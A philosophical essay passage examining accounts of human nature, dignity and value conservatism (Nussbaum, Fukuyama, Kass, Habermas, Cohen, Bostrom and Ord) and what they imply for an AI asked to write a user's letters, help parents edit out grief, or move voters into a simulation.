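Nussbaum includes an item on her list if a life without it would not be worthy of human dignity. She concedes that dignity is vague on its own, so she expects a detailed case for each item. Her case for play begins with women who work all day at a job and then do all the housework and caring at home. This burden cuts them off from friendships, health and political life. She adds that play is part of what makes a human life worthwhile, apart from anything it leads to.

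Nussbaum offers the list as a minimum that a decent government owes its citizens, not as a full account of a good life, so a developer who applied it to an AI would be using it in a new way. The list would at least be less demanding than Hurka's theory, in which the goal is the greatest possible development of everyone, because Nussbaum asks only that each person reach an ample threshold. An AI that served Hurka's goal would have something to improve in every user, including those who were doing well.

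Once the list no longer rests on human nature, it needs another basis. Nussbaum doesn't base it on what people currently want, because unjust conditions often shape those wants, as she argued in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003). Goldin relies on her 1992 paper, which argues that a close study of how people have understood themselves through history yields a fairly definite picture of the human being. He uses that picture to set limits on technology. He thinks joining people's brains into a hive mind would be wrong because nobody in it could still create or experience things of her own choosing. He welcomes drugs that restore emotional balance, but not ones that make someone immune to every unpleasant emotion. He has no objection to prosthetic limbs or to brain implants that treat speech disorders.

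Goldin sees a gap in his own method. Small changes to the brain might add up and alter people's shared picture of a human life, and the list would then change too. He does not know what would prevent this: "I am afraid that I have no answer." Nussbaum's 2011 version handles this problem better because she makes the quality of the argument decisive, not the number of people who accept it. A good argument for protecting grief would still be good if most people had stopped grieving. But it might not persuade them, and an AI that acted on it would then be acting for reasons its users rejected.

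### Why she leaves the use to the person

Nussbaum distinguishes a capability, which is a real opportunity to do or be something, from a functioning, which is actually doing or being it. In an example she takes from Sen, a fasting person and a starving person are equally short of food, so their functioning is the same, but only the fasting person has the capability to eat. She argues that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide what to do with them, as when a state protects religious freedom without making anyone pray.

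She gives two main reasons. Freedom to choose is valuable in itself, even when people leave an option unused. And people with different religious and secular views can all accept a guarantee of opportunities, whereas many would resent having to live by someone else's idea of a good life. The philosopher Richard Arneson, who also uses the approach, disagrees. He has argued that governments should use their power to make people live healthily, not just give them the chance.

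Nussbaum makes some exceptions. She thinks schools may require children to learn, because as adults they will need what they learned, and she rules out destroying a child's capabilities. That would count strongly against the parents in the grief case, because their children would lose the ability to grieve, which is on her list. She also thinks the law should prohibit slavery even if a majority favours it or the slave signs a contract. But she doesn't claim to know whether adults have a right to do other things that would destroy their own capabilities. She thinks people can reasonably disagree about hard drugs and the sale of organs, for example, and mostly leaves such questions to politics.

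### What the lists have in common

These accounts of human nature all include practical reason. Aristotle is left with it after setting aside growth and perception. Hurka treats it as part of the human essence, and Foot thinks we need it to live as humans do. Nussbaum says it organises all the other capabilities on her list.

Affiliation has nearly as much support. Aristotle thought nobody would choose to live without friends, even if they had every other good, and Foot's account of human life depends on people being able to rely on one another. Nussbaum gives affiliation the same organising role as practical reason. Hurka is the exception, because on his theory relationships add to a person's excellence only so far as they develop her body or reason.

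The versions agree least about play. Nussbaum lists it separately, and Foot includes songs and jokes, which come close to it. Aristotle valued amusement mainly as rest that prepares people for serious activity. Hurka's theory would presumably rank chess well above a pillow fight.

The agreement on practical reason also limits what an AI could do to promote the other goods. Nussbaum writes that people who are well nourished but have no say in planning their own health and diet are being cared for like infants. An AI that managed people's lives so that they kept up their friendships and hobbies would treat them in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that many perfectionist goods require self-direction, so nobody can produce them in another person by force, although one can provide conditions that make them easier to achieve. Hurka (2021) adds, in his encyclopedia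 entry *Perfectionism*, that whether a perfectionist theory favours liberty depends largely on whether it counts autonomy as a good.

AI assistance can also weaken practical reason without overruling anyone. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that good assistance is usually understood as helping users reach goals they already have. Ji is more concerned about people who are still working out what to aim for, such as a student who chooses computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, while AI is also transforming the junior jobs the degree used to lead to. If an AI ranks careers for her, she may have plenty of options but little practice in deciding what she wants from any of them. Ji wants developers to judge AI systems partly by whether they protect people's ability to form, question and revise their own goals.

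### The letter writer and the voters

None of these lists includes writing to friends, but on Nussbaum's it would matter as one way of exercising affiliation. If the woman still visits and telephones her friends, she loses little when she stops writing. But if letters were most of the friendship, she may also be losing a central capability, the habit of imagining what a bereaved friend needs to hear.

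Nussbaum's advice to protect the capability and leave its use to the person is hard to follow here. She notes that people usually acquire an ability by using it, and can lose it when they have no opportunity to use it. The woman has the opportunity every day and doesn't take it. At first she is like the person who is fasting, since she could write a letter if she chose. After some years she may be closer to the person who is starving. An AI could have preserved her ability only by getting her to write now and then, which would have meant interfering with her choices.

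The letter writer's contact with her friends has also become less secure. Nussbaum takes from the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit the idea that people should be able to count on having a capability in future. In one of Nussbaum's examples, a woman who lives on a loan from her brothers has real opportunities, but the brothers could demand the money back at any time. The letter writer similarly depends on a company that could raise its prices or close. The preference-based view can easily accommodate this worry, since the letter writer would presumably care about it if she thought about it.

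In the simulation case, much depends on what the voters do once inside. Aristotle denied that someone who slept through life could be happy, and Nussbaum remarks that capabilities would be pointless if people never used them. If the AI only keeps the voters in a pleasant state, every version of the argument counts the move as a great loss. Unless the AI also alters their minds, they can't reply that they have become creatures with a different good, because they would still be human beings with unused capacities. If the voters instead go on making plans, arguing, falling in love and playing games, most of the goods on the lists survive.

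Under Nussbaum's approach, the majority can't take people who voted against the move with them. She holds that capabilities belong to individuals, and that a group may not trade away one member's capabilities for the benefit of the whole. Her approach also gives the AI a reason to keep an exit open, because people who could leave and choose to stay would be like the person who is fasting. It doesn't settle the case of adults who all want to go in and want no exit. Their choice is like a slavery contract in that it permanently hands control of their lives to someone else, but like hard drugs in that the people it harms, if it harms anyone, are the ones who chose it.

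## Dignity as a reason to protect human nature

Nussbaum used dignity only to choose what goes on her list, but Fukuyama, Kass and Habermas argued that redesigning human beings would violate it. French judges relied on dignity to stop a man doing a job he wanted to keep. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV appealed to it in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) that deals with AI. They don't all mean the same thing by the word, and what an AI would have to protect depends on which meaning is used.

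### Equal worth, dignified lives and limits on consent

Dignity often means equal worth. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* describes the best-known version of this idea, Immanuel Kant's. For Kant, all human beings have dignity because they can reason, choose for themselves and act morally, and nobody can lose it or have less of it than anyone else. A torture victim keeps all of their dignity even though the torturer violates it.

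People also use "dignity" for a quality of conduct or of a life. Someone can take a defeat with dignity, or live in a hostel where dignity is hard to maintain. This quality comes in degrees, and people can lose it. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* distinguishes it from equal worth and argues that posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond ours, could have dignity in both senses.

Some writers also treat dignity as a limit on what a person may consent to. Kant held that if something has a price, we can replace it with an equivalent, but that a being with dignity has no equivalent. He concluded that people may not treat themselves as things for sale, and he objected even to selling a tooth.

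Equal worth is an awkward basis for protecting human capacities. If nobody can lose it, then no drug or gene edit can take it away, and children who can't grieve have as much of it as anyone. An argument from equal worth to keeping grief needs another premise. Fukuyama adds that our worth depends on our nature, and Habermas that designing a child fails to treat the child as an equal. People can lose the dignity of a dignified life, but anyone who appeals to it has to say which lives are dignified, which is the perfectionist's problem again. Refusing an informed adult who is asking only about his own life requires a limit on consent.

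### Macklin's charge

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote that "dignity is a useless concept". *Dignity as recognition respect* quotes her as saying that it "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". She found that in medical ethics, respecting a patient's dignity usually meant getting consent, keeping confidences and not discriminating. If she is right, dignity gives an AI no reason to protect a capacity that someone freely gives up, and the AI respects the letter writer by writing her letters for her.

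*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* replies that if respecting people's worth only meant respecting their autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate dignity, which only some libertarians would accept. The slavery example is not decisive, though. John Stuart Mill, a strong defender of liberty, argued against enforcing slavery contracts because a man who sells himself gives up all his later freedom. Poverty restricts people's choices too, so Macklin could object to both without mentioning dignity.

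A harder case for Macklin is a patient in a permanent coma whose nurses make fun of him. He has no choices for them to override and will never know about the mockery, yet most people would say they wrong him. Macklin could answer that they fail to respect a person. But then she has to explain what respecting a person involves when he has no autonomy, which is much of what writers on dignity are trying to explain.

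Accounts of dignity differ on whether infants have it. The philosopher Suzy Killmister defines dignity as "the inherent capacity for upholding one's principles", so infants don't have it, although they still matter morally. *Dignity as recognition respect*, which discusses three British disputes over life support for infants, extends dignity to people who can't yet act on principles or never will. On Killmister's definition, the children in the grief case would have no dignity to violate when their parents made the request.

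### A ban on throwing a man who wanted to be thrown

Dignity and autonomy clearly conflicted in one well-known case. In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began working in shows at discotheques where customers threw him onto an air bed. He wore protective gear, and the throws were short. The French record was 3.30 metres, according to *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (Frydman, 1995). That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned a show, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence later banned another. Wackenheim challenged both bans and at first he won. The court in Versailles held that even an affront to dignity could not justify a ban without special local circumstances, and the court in Marseille found no affront to dignity.

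In October 1995 the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, reversed both judgments. Its ruling, *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), treats respect for human dignity as part of the public order that mayors must protect. The judges reasoned that the show used a disabled person as a projectile, so a mayor could ban it even though Wackenheim took part freely and for pay and the organisers had taken care of his safety. French law had never before counted dignity as part of public order, as Morsang-sur-Orge (2025) noted in its programme for a conference on the ruling's thirtieth anniversary.

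The ruling is short, and most of the reasoning is in the opinion that Patrick Frydman, an independent adviser to the judges, wrote for them. He fully reported Wackenheim's side, including that Wackenheim had been lonely and unemployed before the job. It brought him 20,000 francs a month, a place in a troupe and, for the first time in his life, real ambitions. Frydman found this morally embarrassing, but he didn't think it changed the answer. He argued that dignity was absolute and could not vary with each person's opinion of it, just as a victim's consent does not make violence legal. He thought the pay made matters worse. He added that one man's advantage should not outweigh the humiliation of a whole community, and that the law already protects people from themselves by requiring seat belts.

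The seat-belt comparison is weak because drivers also want to avoid the injuries that seat belts prevent, whereas Wackenheim saw nothing in his job to avoid. The point about humiliation is much better. The national association of people of short stature had condemned the shows, and if drunk customers learn to pick up a man with dwarfism by a handle, other people with dwarfism may suffer. But that is harm to others, which even Bostrom would let the law prevent, so the argument doesn't depend on limiting what Wackenheim may consent to. If the same throw happened in private, among friends, hardly anyone else would be humiliated. Frydman's absolute conception of dignity would still forbid it, but I suspect few readers of his opinion would agree with him.

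Wackenheim then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, arguing that dignity consists in having a job and that France had no work for people like him. He lost again in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), but on narrower grounds, because the Committee considered only his claim of discrimination. It found that the ban singled out people with dwarfism for an objective reason, since nobody else could be thrown, and it accepted that France needed the ban to protect public order, including dignity. It dismissed his complaint about private life because he had never raised it in the French courts. It did not discuss whether people may waive their own dignity, so the decision supports overriding consent less than the outcome suggests.

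*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* presents the case as a conflict between human rights centred on dignity and those centred on agency. But on Killmister's definition, Wackenheim could appeal to dignity too, because the ban stopped him from living by standards he had thought about and accepted.

Frydman also saw that ideas of dignity change. A century earlier, he wrote, erotic shows had probably shocked the French more than fairground displays of people with deformities, and in 1924 the Conseil d'Etat had let a mayor ban a boxing match for offending "moral hygiene". He still thought the concept of an affront to dignity was narrow enough to prevent abuse. In January 2014 the court relied on dignity again in an order against a show by the comedian Dieudonné. *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* calls the order controversial.

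An AI that refused requests on Frydman's grounds would be applying its developers' ideas about what degrades people, and in far more areas of life than a mayor deals with. Unless it adopted his absolute version, it would have little reason to refuse in the letters and simulation cases, since neither the letter writer nor the voters humiliate anyone. Refusing could also harm the person the AI meant to protect, as happened to Wackenheim, who was out of work after the ruling led the company to give up the shows.

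### Fukuyama's Factor X

The French judges were protecting a man from other people's treatment of him. Fukuyama wanted to protect what makes people deserve good treatment at all. In *Our Posthuman Future* he imagined taking away everything accidental about a person, such as skin colour, looks and even intelligence. He thought that something would remain that deserves a minimum of respect, and he called it Factor X. His argument goes roughly like this:

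1. Liberal societies give all human beings equal rights, although human beings differ in every ability anyone can measure.
2. Equal rights are justified only if all humans share something that matters more than those differences.
3. What they share, Factor X, is no single ability. It is the way reason, language, moral choice, sociability and the human range of emotions fit together, and it depends on our biology.
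4. Technology could change that biology enough for some people to lose Factor X.
5. Equal rights would then lose their justification.

Dignity here means equal worth, but Fukuyama makes it depend on something people could lose. He considers emotions a large part of it. He also thinks that compassion, courage and solidarity grow out of the ways people face pain and death, so he would have grounds to object to the parents in the grief case.

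*Transhumanism* (Bostrom, 2004) answered an article in which Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Bostrom doubted that there is a human essence, but his main objection was that worth doesn't depend on one. We would not deny moral status to a visitor from space who had consciousness and moral agency like ours because she wasn't human. Fukuyama could define the essence more broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, but then both the visitor and people with longer lives and better memories would have it, and enhancement would no longer threaten it.

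The example of the visitor seems to me decisive against the second premise as it stands.

Equal rights don't need a shared human biology to justify them. That leaves Fukuyama's prediction that people would stop treating one another as equals if the differences between them grew large enough. He feared a world in which some people came with saddles on their backs and others with boots and spurs, an image he took from Thomas Jefferson. Bostrom accepts that discrimination against enhanced people, or in their favour, is a real danger, and he wants enhancements to be cheap and widely available. It is hard to know whether that would be enough. People have often enslaved others who shared their biology, so a common nature has never guaranteed equal treatment, though it may have made equality easier to argue for.

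An essay in The New Atlantis (2008), written for the President's Council on Bioethics, presses this worry, arguing that transhumanists find dignity in overcoming what nature gave us, so they are bound to think little of people as they are, and that anyone who stayed unimproved could expect "pity and condescension". This is only partly fair to Bostrom, since a person can think a grandmaster plays better chess than she does without thinking he should have more votes. But the essay makes a good point about standards with the example of a man who used tattoos and surgery to look like a cat. If every freely chosen change is dignified, dignity can't help people decide which changes to make or help an AI decide what to tell the parents.

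### Kass on repugnance and having children

Kass thought people often recognise an affront to dignity before they can explain it. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), published a few months after the news of Dolly the cloned sheep, he argued that the disgust most people felt at cloning a human being was evidence against it. He compared this disgust to people's reaction to incest between a father and his adult daughter, or to eating human flesh. Most people could not give a complete argument against either practice, but would not conclude from this that it is acceptable. He admitted that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now accept some things that used to disgust them.

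That admission weakens his case considerably. Many white Americans once felt disgust at marriages between black and white people. Kass himself opposed in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s, but millions of people have been born that way since 1978 without causing widespread disgust. Disgust may be a good reason to look for an argument, but an AI that simply learned what disgusts people would learn their prejudices too.

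Kass argued that a couple who conceive a child don't decide what the child will be like, but receive someone who came into the world as they did. Parents who clone or design a child decide much of this in advance, and Kass thought this made their relation to the child like that of a maker to a product, however much they loved the child. Sandel's idea of children as gifts is similar. The dignity at stake is mostly a quality of how the parents act and how the family lives, and a designed child could still have the same worth as any other.

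Kass also feared that technology would lead to something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are contented, shallow and incapable of deep love. Bostrom answered that Huxley's rulers use technology to cripple people's moral and intellectual capacities, which is the opposite of enhancement. This answer works well as a defence of better memory, but it also brings Bostrom close to Kass on grief. In the novel, the state gives children sweets in a hospital for the dying so that they will grow up not minding death. The parents in the grief case want a similar result from kinder motives. If Bostrom would also call their edit crippling, he needs some view of which capacities people are better off having, which is what Kass had asked for.

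### Habermas on the designed child

Habermas tried to do without such a view. He thought that people in modern societies would never agree on what a good life is, so he asked what they need in order to live as free and equal people who disagree. His argument against designing children has two parts, one about freedom and one about equality:

1. To lead her own life, a person has to be able to see herself as its sole author.
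2. To belong to a community of equals, she has to stand in relations with others that could in principle run the other way.
3. Parents who choose a child's traits act on their own preferences, and she can never answer back or undo the choice.
4. So she can't see herself as the sole author of her life, and she can't see herself as her designers' equal.

Parents also shape children by bringing them up, but Habermas argued that a teenager can challenge her upbringing and eventually throw much of it off, which she can't do with genes her parents chose. He made an exception for genetic changes that prevent serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree to them.

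Bostrom replied that a designed person who thinks she has no choice over her life is mistaken. She has as much choice as she would if chance had selected her genes, and possibly more, since good health and a wide range of talents make more lives possible than they rule out. This is a strong answer to the objection about freedom but a weaker one to the objection about equality, because nobody has a relationship with chance. A woman whose musical gift is an accident can ignore it without disappointing anyone, but if her parents paid for it, they have a stake in what she does with it.

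Even so, Habermas's argument relies heavily on how designed people will see themselves, and he had no evidence about that. Some might resent their parents, while others might feel about their genes much as people now feel about the schools their parents chose. His argument also seems to require that these people learn that they were designed.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV's encyclical is the fullest recent attempt to apply dignity to AI. Paragraphs 112 to 126 deal with human limits, transhumanism and the essence of humanity, which Leo finds in the capacity for relationship and love. Catholic commentators differ on how much of this depends on faith. The National Catholic Register's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* article reads Leo as starting from a natural humanism, using terms such as "dignity, justice and fraternity" that aren't specifically Christian, because the idea that God became human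 would mean nothing to people who have lost a sense of human greatness. America Magazine's *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (2026) places the source of dignity in God's action, which gives people "an origin and a destination that no machine or model shares".

People can remain committed to the equal worth of every person without the theology, but that worth becomes harder to justify. In Catholic teaching, people have it because God creates and loves them, whatever their abilities. Kant bases it on reason, which makes the worth of infants hard to explain, and Fukuyama bases it on human biology, which could change. Still, people can agree on equal worth while disagreeing about its source. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions around the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, reported a colleague's remark that they all agreed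 on the rights provided nobody asked them why.

Respect for human limits is harder to defend without religious belief. Believers can see their limits as a reminder that they are creatures who depend on God. Otherwise, each limit needs its own defence, and many, such as our old helplessness against smallpox, have none. It is still plausible that people need one another because they get ill, grow old and can't manage alone, and that a good deal of love and loyalty develops from that need. But this doesn't show how much frailty is enough, and parents still loved their children after vaccines made childhood safer.

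The claim about relationship and love is the strongest, since Aristotle and Nussbaum reached something similar without relying on revelation. It would face Hull's objection if it were used to define what is human, because some people with severe brain damage can't form relationships and many dogs can. A Christian can answer that God loves those people whatever they can give in return. Someone who doesn't believe in God would do better to treat it as a claim about what matters most in a human life, which makes it a fairly modest perfectionist claim. An AI that accepted it would have a reason to care whether the letter writer's friends are still getting to know her or only her assistant's prose.

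The theology doesn't clearly favour keeping human nature as it is, either. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, Delio objects that Leo's answer to what it means to be human in the age of AI amounts to "remain", which she considers too small for the tradition he invokes. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist in her title, believed humanity was still evolving towards God. Developers who wanted to build on Catholic teaching would have to choose between these views, though Leo warns in paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas* against letting a few people set AI's morality.

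### What dignity adds in the grief case

The parents in the grief case are choosing for their children, so an AI could refuse them without relying on Frydman's limit on consent. But it would need a reason beyond the children's equal worth, which they would keep whatever happened to them.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing disease because parents can assume that a child would agree to it, as with cystic fibrosis. An AI can apply the same test when parents want a child who can't grieve. It is much less clear that the child would agree to that. Some bereaved people would gladly have been spared the pain, and others would be appalled at the thought of not having felt it. So the parents can't presume consent, and the AI can tell them so without first deciding whether grief is good.

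The parents could reply that once the edit exists, leaving it out is also a choice. A daughter who spends years devastated by her brother's death could tell them that they might have spared her, and she couldn't undo their decision either. Habermas would say that they left her with a nature nobody had designed. This may not console her, but she would at least understand what she was objecting to, and she could still look for relief.

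Bostrom's list of desirable enhancements includes "more control over emotions", which is not the same as having fewer of them. Following that idea, the AI could instead propose that the children grow up able to grieve and, as adults, have a safe treatment available if grief became unbearable. That would meet most of Habermas's objection, because each of them would decide for herself. Kass would probably still object. If a widow could end her grief whenever she liked, continuing to grieve would be partly her own decision, and she might wonder what her friends thought of her for stopping or not stopping. That is a real drawback, but she could weigh it herself, which the children in the parents' original plan could never do.

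## Keeping what exists because it exists

People often want to keep something without believing it is the best of its kind. A town may vote to keep its old library even though a new one would be warmer and easier to use. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist for most of his life, thought this conservative attitude was often right. His defence of it lets someone argue for protecting a human capacity by showing only that it is valuable and that people already have it. They don't first have to say what makes us human or what gives us dignity.

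### Cohen's defence of existing value

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a museum could burn a good painting and receive a slightly better one in exchange. The exchange would leave the world with more beauty, but anyone who valued the painting as the particular thing it is would have a reason to refuse. Cohen also describes a more personal way of valuing, which depends on a thing's relation to the person who values it. His example was an old pencil eraser he had used for most of his career and wanted to keep.

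Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. However good the new children are, Job has reason to wish he had not lost the first ones. Nebel, following Cohen, thinks that valuing a thing can be like loving a person in this respect.

In the letters case, this gives the woman's friends a reason to prefer her own clumsy condolences to the AI's better ones. They have a correspondence with a particular person, and the AI's letters would replace her half of it, even if they were better written. This reason applies whether or not letter writing is a central human capability. But Ralf Bader notes in his review *Finding Oneself in the Other*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that the reason isn't absolute. If her own letters were so rare that the friendships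 were dying, the AI's might be worth the loss.

Philosophers disagree about whether the reason still applies when nobody minds the change. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on people's attachment to things and the pain of losing them. On that account, if a letter writer and their friends are content, the writer has lost nothing that an AI should have protected. Cohen holds that a valuable thing can deserve to be kept even if nobody is attached to it. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of Cohen's examples don't need a special principle. If a thing's history is part of its value, a new painting that looks better than an old one may be less valuable overall, and then someone who simply wanted the most value would also keep the old one.

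Cohen's argument is less useful in the grief case. The children don't exist yet, so the edit wouldn't take grief away from anyone who has it. Practices such as funerals and visits to the bereaved do already exist, and people might abandon them if few could grieve. One family's edit would hardly affect these practices, but an AI that gave the same help to every family that asked could end them.

The argument also needs a judgment about which existing things are valuable. Cohen's example of a mixed case was ancient Egypt, which had both the pyramids and slavery. Still, this judgment is easier than the perfectionist's, because people who disagree about the best human life can often agree that a particular friendship or custom is good.

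### Agar on what is valuable to beings like us

Nicholas Agar, who used the pod people to explain what makes an enhancement radical, argues from the value of kinds of experience rather than of particular things. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he opposed radical enhancement on the basis of species-relativism, his term for the view that an experience can be valuable to members of one species without being valuable to members of another. He had earlier defended milder changes, and Sandel's essay in The Atlantic (2004) quotes him as an advocate of "liberal eugenics", under which parents may choose their children's traits and the state stays neutral.

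Chess gives some idea of what Agar means. Computers play far better than any grandmaster, but most people would rather watch two grandmasters, because they can imagine being nervous and short of time in the same position. A being who saw every winning line at once might find such a match dull, along with much of our friendship and conversation. If Agar is right, people who became such beings would lose goods that matter to them now and gain others they now have no reason to want.

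Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, give an example that challenges this view, although they don't direct it at Agar. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry, music or humour, which we are glad to have. Agar could consistently say that the tribe would have been right to refuse and that we are right to be glad. But then species-relativism doesn't show that the later state is worse, only that those deciding beforehand may have good reason not to want it. That might be enough for an AI that serves people living now, unless they want the change anyway.

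Agar's argument applies to the simulation case only if the AI changes the voters' minds. Voters who keep human minds can go on valuing chess and friendship as they do now.

### Sandel on mastery

Cohen thought that we must also accept some things as given. Nebel quotes him as calling an attitude of mastery over everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". Sandel similarly objects to the drive to mastery. Unlike Habermas, he doesn't think that parents who design a child take away her freedom, since no child chooses her own genes. He thinks that parenthood teaches "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May, and that designing children would weaken this attitude.

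May distinguished accepting love, which affirms a child as she is, from transforming love, which tries to improve her. Children need both. Sandel thinks ambitious parents already do too much transforming, with tutors and tennis camps, and that genetic enhancement would make this worse. He doesn't object to medicine, because he thinks healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish. But his argument then depends partly on a view of which capacities are natural, and the appeal to gifts was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

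Sandel also predicts that parents would become responsible for traits that used to be a matter of luck. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might blame him for being too short. Sandel expects successful people to feel less obliged to help others, too. He compares this to health insurance, which healthy people buy because they don't know whether they will fall ill. If they could find out from genetic tests, those with good prospects would drop their coverage, and everyone else would pay more.

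The prediction about responsibility is believable, but the one about solidarity is weaker. A woman whose parents paid for her musical talent would still have reason to think herself lucky, because she did no more to earn it than a woman born with it by chance. Sandel offers no psychological evidence on whether she would actually think so.

Sandel's argument fits the simulation case better than the genetic cases he wrote about. If the AI keeps the voters content by removing whatever would upset them, nothing unwelcome will ever happen to them again. For example, they could never have a difficult new neighbour who became a friend after some years. Sandel would see that as a serious loss, even if the voters never missed it.

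### Why evolution hasn't already done it

There is also a cautious reason to keep existing traits, which is that they may do work nobody has noticed. Oddly enough, one of the most useful versions of this argument comes from defenders of enhancement. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), took seriously the thought that people who tinker with complex evolved systems often damage them. In an updated version, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, propose that anyone who wants to enhance a human trait should first ask why, if the change is so beneficial, we have not already evolved that way. They describe three kinds of good answer:

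- **Conditions have changed.** The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. A hungrier brain was dangerous when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries could now feed one easily.
- **Evolution couldn't do it.** No organism can grow diamond teeth. Evolution may also be unable to get rid of the appendix, because it works in small steps and a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected.
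- **We want something different.** Evolution favours traits that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not they make anyone happy. That explains why we have no natural off-switch for fertility, and why contraception can still be good for us.

If nobody can give a plausible answer, Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution. They mention mice that were genetically engineered to have better memories but also became more sensitive to pain. A good answer removes one reason to expect a change to fail, but it doesn't guarantee that the change is safe.

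Bostrom and colleagues think a treatment that raised people's usual level of happiness, or reduced some painful emotions, would pass. Anxiety and sadness probably helped our ancestors survive, but we value happiness beyond what it contributes to survival and reproduction. This might encourage the parents in the grief case, but they would need to know why evolution left us able to grieve. Perhaps grief is only a by-product of attachment that natural selection could not remove separately, in which case a skilled engineer might be able to. Or perhaps the distress of losing someone belongs to the same system that makes parents search for a missing child and watch the others more closely. Children without that system might grow up to be careless parents. When several explanations are plausible and have different implications, Bostrom and colleagues recommend weighing the odds, gathering more evidence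 or trying something else, so an AI that followed this advice would tell the parents to wait.

Evolution doesn't explain customs such as letter writing, but a similar caution applies to them. Bostrom and colleagues quote G. K. Chesterton's 1929 passage about a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton thought the reformer should first find out what the fence was for. The letter writer thinks her letters were for delivering sympathy, which the AI does perfectly well. But writing them may also have made her sit down and think about a friend for half an hour.

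### The reversal test

All these arguments favour the status quo, which people tend to favour anyway. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some with a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of those with the more reliable supply chose to keep what they had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's. It is unlikely that each group just happened to have the service that suited it.

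Bostrom and Ord call it status quo bias when people wrongly judge an option to be better because it is the existing one. They propose a test for it:

1. Someone says that raising a trait, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering the same trait would be good.
3. If she says that this would be bad too, she believes that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it.
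4. Most levels of most traits are not like that, so she has to explain why this one is.
5. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test to *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the President's Council on Bioethics. The council worried about much longer lives, but said it would not want shorter ones and did not regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord think it should have explained this position. Sandel may have a better answer to the test, because he thinks parents already have too much influence over their children and would like them to have less.

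Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons for keeping human intelligence at its present level, and they think all four fail. One is that evolution has already found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But our ancestors didn't have to read or do algebra, and evolution didn't select for what makes life go well. Another is the expense and disruption of change. That may be reason enough for the United States not to adopt the metric system, or for leaving everyone's height alone when clothes and doorways fit us as we are. Bostrom and Ord reply that with intelligence, society would bear the expense and disruption once and keep the benefits.

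She can also appeal to risk if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that the gains could be enormous and that cleverer people might prevent other disasters. Finally, she can argue that we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no duty to replace them with different people who would live better. A large enough enhancement might amount to such a replacement. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

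### Poison in the water

People can disagree about how much weight these explanations deserve, so Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. They imagine that a chemical has entered the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that will permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. It seems obvious that people should take it.

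Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than anyone was before the accident, because the therapy will still be working and the poison won't. They could prevent this by pouring more poison into the water, which Bostrom and Ord think would be absurd. If it is good to let intelligence rise then, it is hard to see why it would be bad to produce the same rise now, in a population that was never poisoned. Bostrom and Ord argue that the judgment against adding poison already takes account of evolution, transition costs, risk and effects on personal identity, since all of these would matter just as much when the chemical disappeared.

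The example is very effective, but perhaps partly because it involves poison. Many people think it is wrong to damage anyone's brain, whatever level of intelligence would result, and this could explain their reaction even if they have no view about which level is best. Bostrom and Ord accept that such moral rules may distinguish the two situations, and claim only that the consequences would be about equally good. Clarke (2016) questions their method more generally, arguing that defenders of the status quo have another way to meet the burden of proof and that the simple test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

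*Wisdom of the Established Pattern (2023)* defends the bias itself, arguing that such inborn inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. But an inborn inclination can stop being useful. The taste for sugar was once adaptive, and it now makes people ill.

### Nebel's partial rescue

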